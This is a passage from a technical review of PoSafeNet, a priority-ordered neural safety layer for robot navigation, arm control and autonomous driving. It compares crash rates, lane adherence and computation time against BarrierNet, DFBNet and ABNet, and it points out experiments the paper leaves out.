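| BarrierNet, obstacles only | 0% | 29% | −4.23 |
| ABNet, all constraints | 75% | 7% | −0.03 |
| ABNet, obstacles only | 0% | 31% | −2.24 |
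| PoSafeNet, mixture | 0% | 20% | −0.93 |
| PoSafeNet, hard selection | 0% | 37% | −0.63 |

DFBNet and BarrierNet enforced the same constraints with no ranking and behaved in opposite ways. BarrierNet stayed in its lane and crashed in every run. DFBNet never crashed, but it spent almost exactly as much time outside the lane as it did with no lane constraint at all. Its lane constraints can't have had much effect, since hard constraints would have kept it in the lane. Wong and colleagues don't say whether the QPs in this task had slack. In practice, DFBNet prioritized avoiding obstacles and BarrierNet prioritized staying in the lane, although no designer had chosen either order.

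PoSafeNet avoided crashes, but so did DFBNet and both other methods once they had no lane constraint. With no crashes in 100 runs, the true crash rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). The methods differed in how the car left its lane. The mixture spent about half as much time outside the lane as DFBNet. Hard selection spent about as long outside as DFBNet but didn't go nearly as far.

These baselines did much better in earlier tests by some of the same researchers. In *ABNet*, which also used VISTA, the network with no safety layer crashed in 6% of runs, DFBNet in 4% and BarrierNet in 3%. ABNet always got past the obstacle without crashing, while DFBNet got past it in only 39% of runs and BarrierNet in 33%, mainly because those two had learned to brake in front of it.

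The tasks aren't identical, so the crash rates aren't directly comparable. Still, BarrierNet's rise from 3% to 100% suggests that the results depend heavily on the test conditions and the training. Wei Xiao and Daniela Rus worked on BarrierNet, ABNet and PoSafeNet, so unfamiliarity with the baselines probably doesn't explain the rise. The PoSafeNet experiments don't include repeated training runs, so they don't show how much the results vary by chance.

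### Different orders in the driving controller

Wong and colleagues also trained PoSafeNet with the lane edges ranked above obstacles, to see how much the order matters. The car never left its lane but crashed in 59% of runs, which is strong evidence that the ranking controls which constraint the car gives up. This behaviour resembles BarrierNet's with all constraints enforced.

The evidence for keeping several priority orders is weaker. A version with a single hand-chosen order, which ranked obstacles first and the lane edges in a fixed sequence, also had no crashes. It spent 32% of the time outside the lane, compared with 37% for hard selection, but strayed much further, with a worst lane margin of −6.15. Wong and colleagues conclude that hard selection improves lane adherence, but it reduced only how far the car strayed, not how long it spent outside the lane.

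The PoSafeNet paper attributes the large lane departures to the fixed order, which it says enforces obstacle avoidance first and leaves too little control for the lane. But the obstacle projection comes last, and hard selection also ends up with a single order that gives obstacles top priority. The two controllers can therefore differ only in the order of the lane edges, which normally has no effect on the projections. Different learned commands are a more likely explanation, and another training run might have changed the result.

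The mixture did better than the fixed order on both lane-keeping measures, so averaging several heads may well help. Testing a controller that averages several heads with the same order would show whether the different orders contribute anything.

An appendix compares the two-level order, in which obstacles rank above lane edges, with a four-level order. The four levels, from highest to lowest, are obstacles, lane edges, speed limits and closeness to the centreline. Each of the lower three contains two opposite limits, such as a maximum and a minimum speed, so this partial order has eight linear extensions.

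With four levels, the car drove more slowly and stayed closer to the centre. Wong and colleagues report that it still avoided collisions and kept to its lane, but they show only heatmaps of its position and speed, not crash rates. A designer can evidently add preferences at the bottom of the priority order and see them in the car's behaviour, but we can't tell from the heatmaps whether safety stays exactly the same.

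### Computation time

PoSafeNet was much faster than the QP layers. The recorded navigation trajectories had about 360 steps each. If the test runs were as long, PoSafeNet took about 0.8 milliseconds per step with hard selection and 4 milliseconds with the mixture, compared with 18 milliseconds for DFBNet with slack and 101 milliseconds for ABNet. On the robot arm, hard selection was about 17 times as fast as BarrierNet with slack, and the mixture was about nine times as fast.

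Training was also quick, taking about a minute for navigation, 24 seconds for the arm and 50 minutes for driving. In a separate timing test with three constraints, PoSafeNet took about as long as an ordinary network and far less time than ABNet.

All of the QP layers used qpth, a solver that came with a 2017 method for differentiable QPs. The published version of *ABNet* has a closed-form layer that needs no solver, but Wong and colleagues used ABNet's QP version because, they say, the closed-form layer handles at most two constraints.

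*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer layer that finds the nearest allowed output by repeating simple steps. The paper reports that the layer reaches moderately accurate solutions faster than traditional solvers, especially when a network processes many problems together, as in training. Nobody has compared this layer with PoSafeNet.

After training, the robot needs the QP's solution but not its derivatives, so a designer could replace qpth with an ordinary solver. One such solver, DAQP, solved the steering controller's six-level hierarchy, a much larger problem, in under 10 milliseconds. The hardware was different, but the slow times for DFBNet and BarrierNet are probably due more to qpth than to QPs in general.

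### Missing comparisons

The experiments don't include a hierarchical QP, the obvious comparison for the arm and the car. It could put obstacles at the first level and both lane edges at the second, without ranking one edge above the other. If it performed as well as PoSafeNet, the benefit would come from ranking the constraints rather than from the projections or the multiple heads.

A simpler test would use an ordinary QP with slack on the lane edges only, like the quadruped's Relaxed-CBF-QP. It would also help to test a range of slack weights, because Wong and colleagues tried only one slack setting, and on the G1 humanoid r-SSA matched p-SSA once its weight was well chosen.

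The tasks are also small, each with two command components and a handful of constraints, whereas the humanoid in clutter had hundreds of constraints. More importantly, none of the tasks clearly contains a conflict between unranked constraints. Wong and colleagues say the navigation constraints don't interfere with each other, and the unranked pairs on the arm and in the car are opposite limits that normally leave room between them. A car passing a cyclist on a narrow road would better test what a partial order adds.

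No independent replication seems to have appeared since the preprint came out in February 2026. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* discusses PoSafeNet but doesn't repeat its experiments. It also points to recent mathematical work on convergence under partial orders. A reinforcement-learning version of PoSafeNet would need that work to prove that training reaches a good policy.
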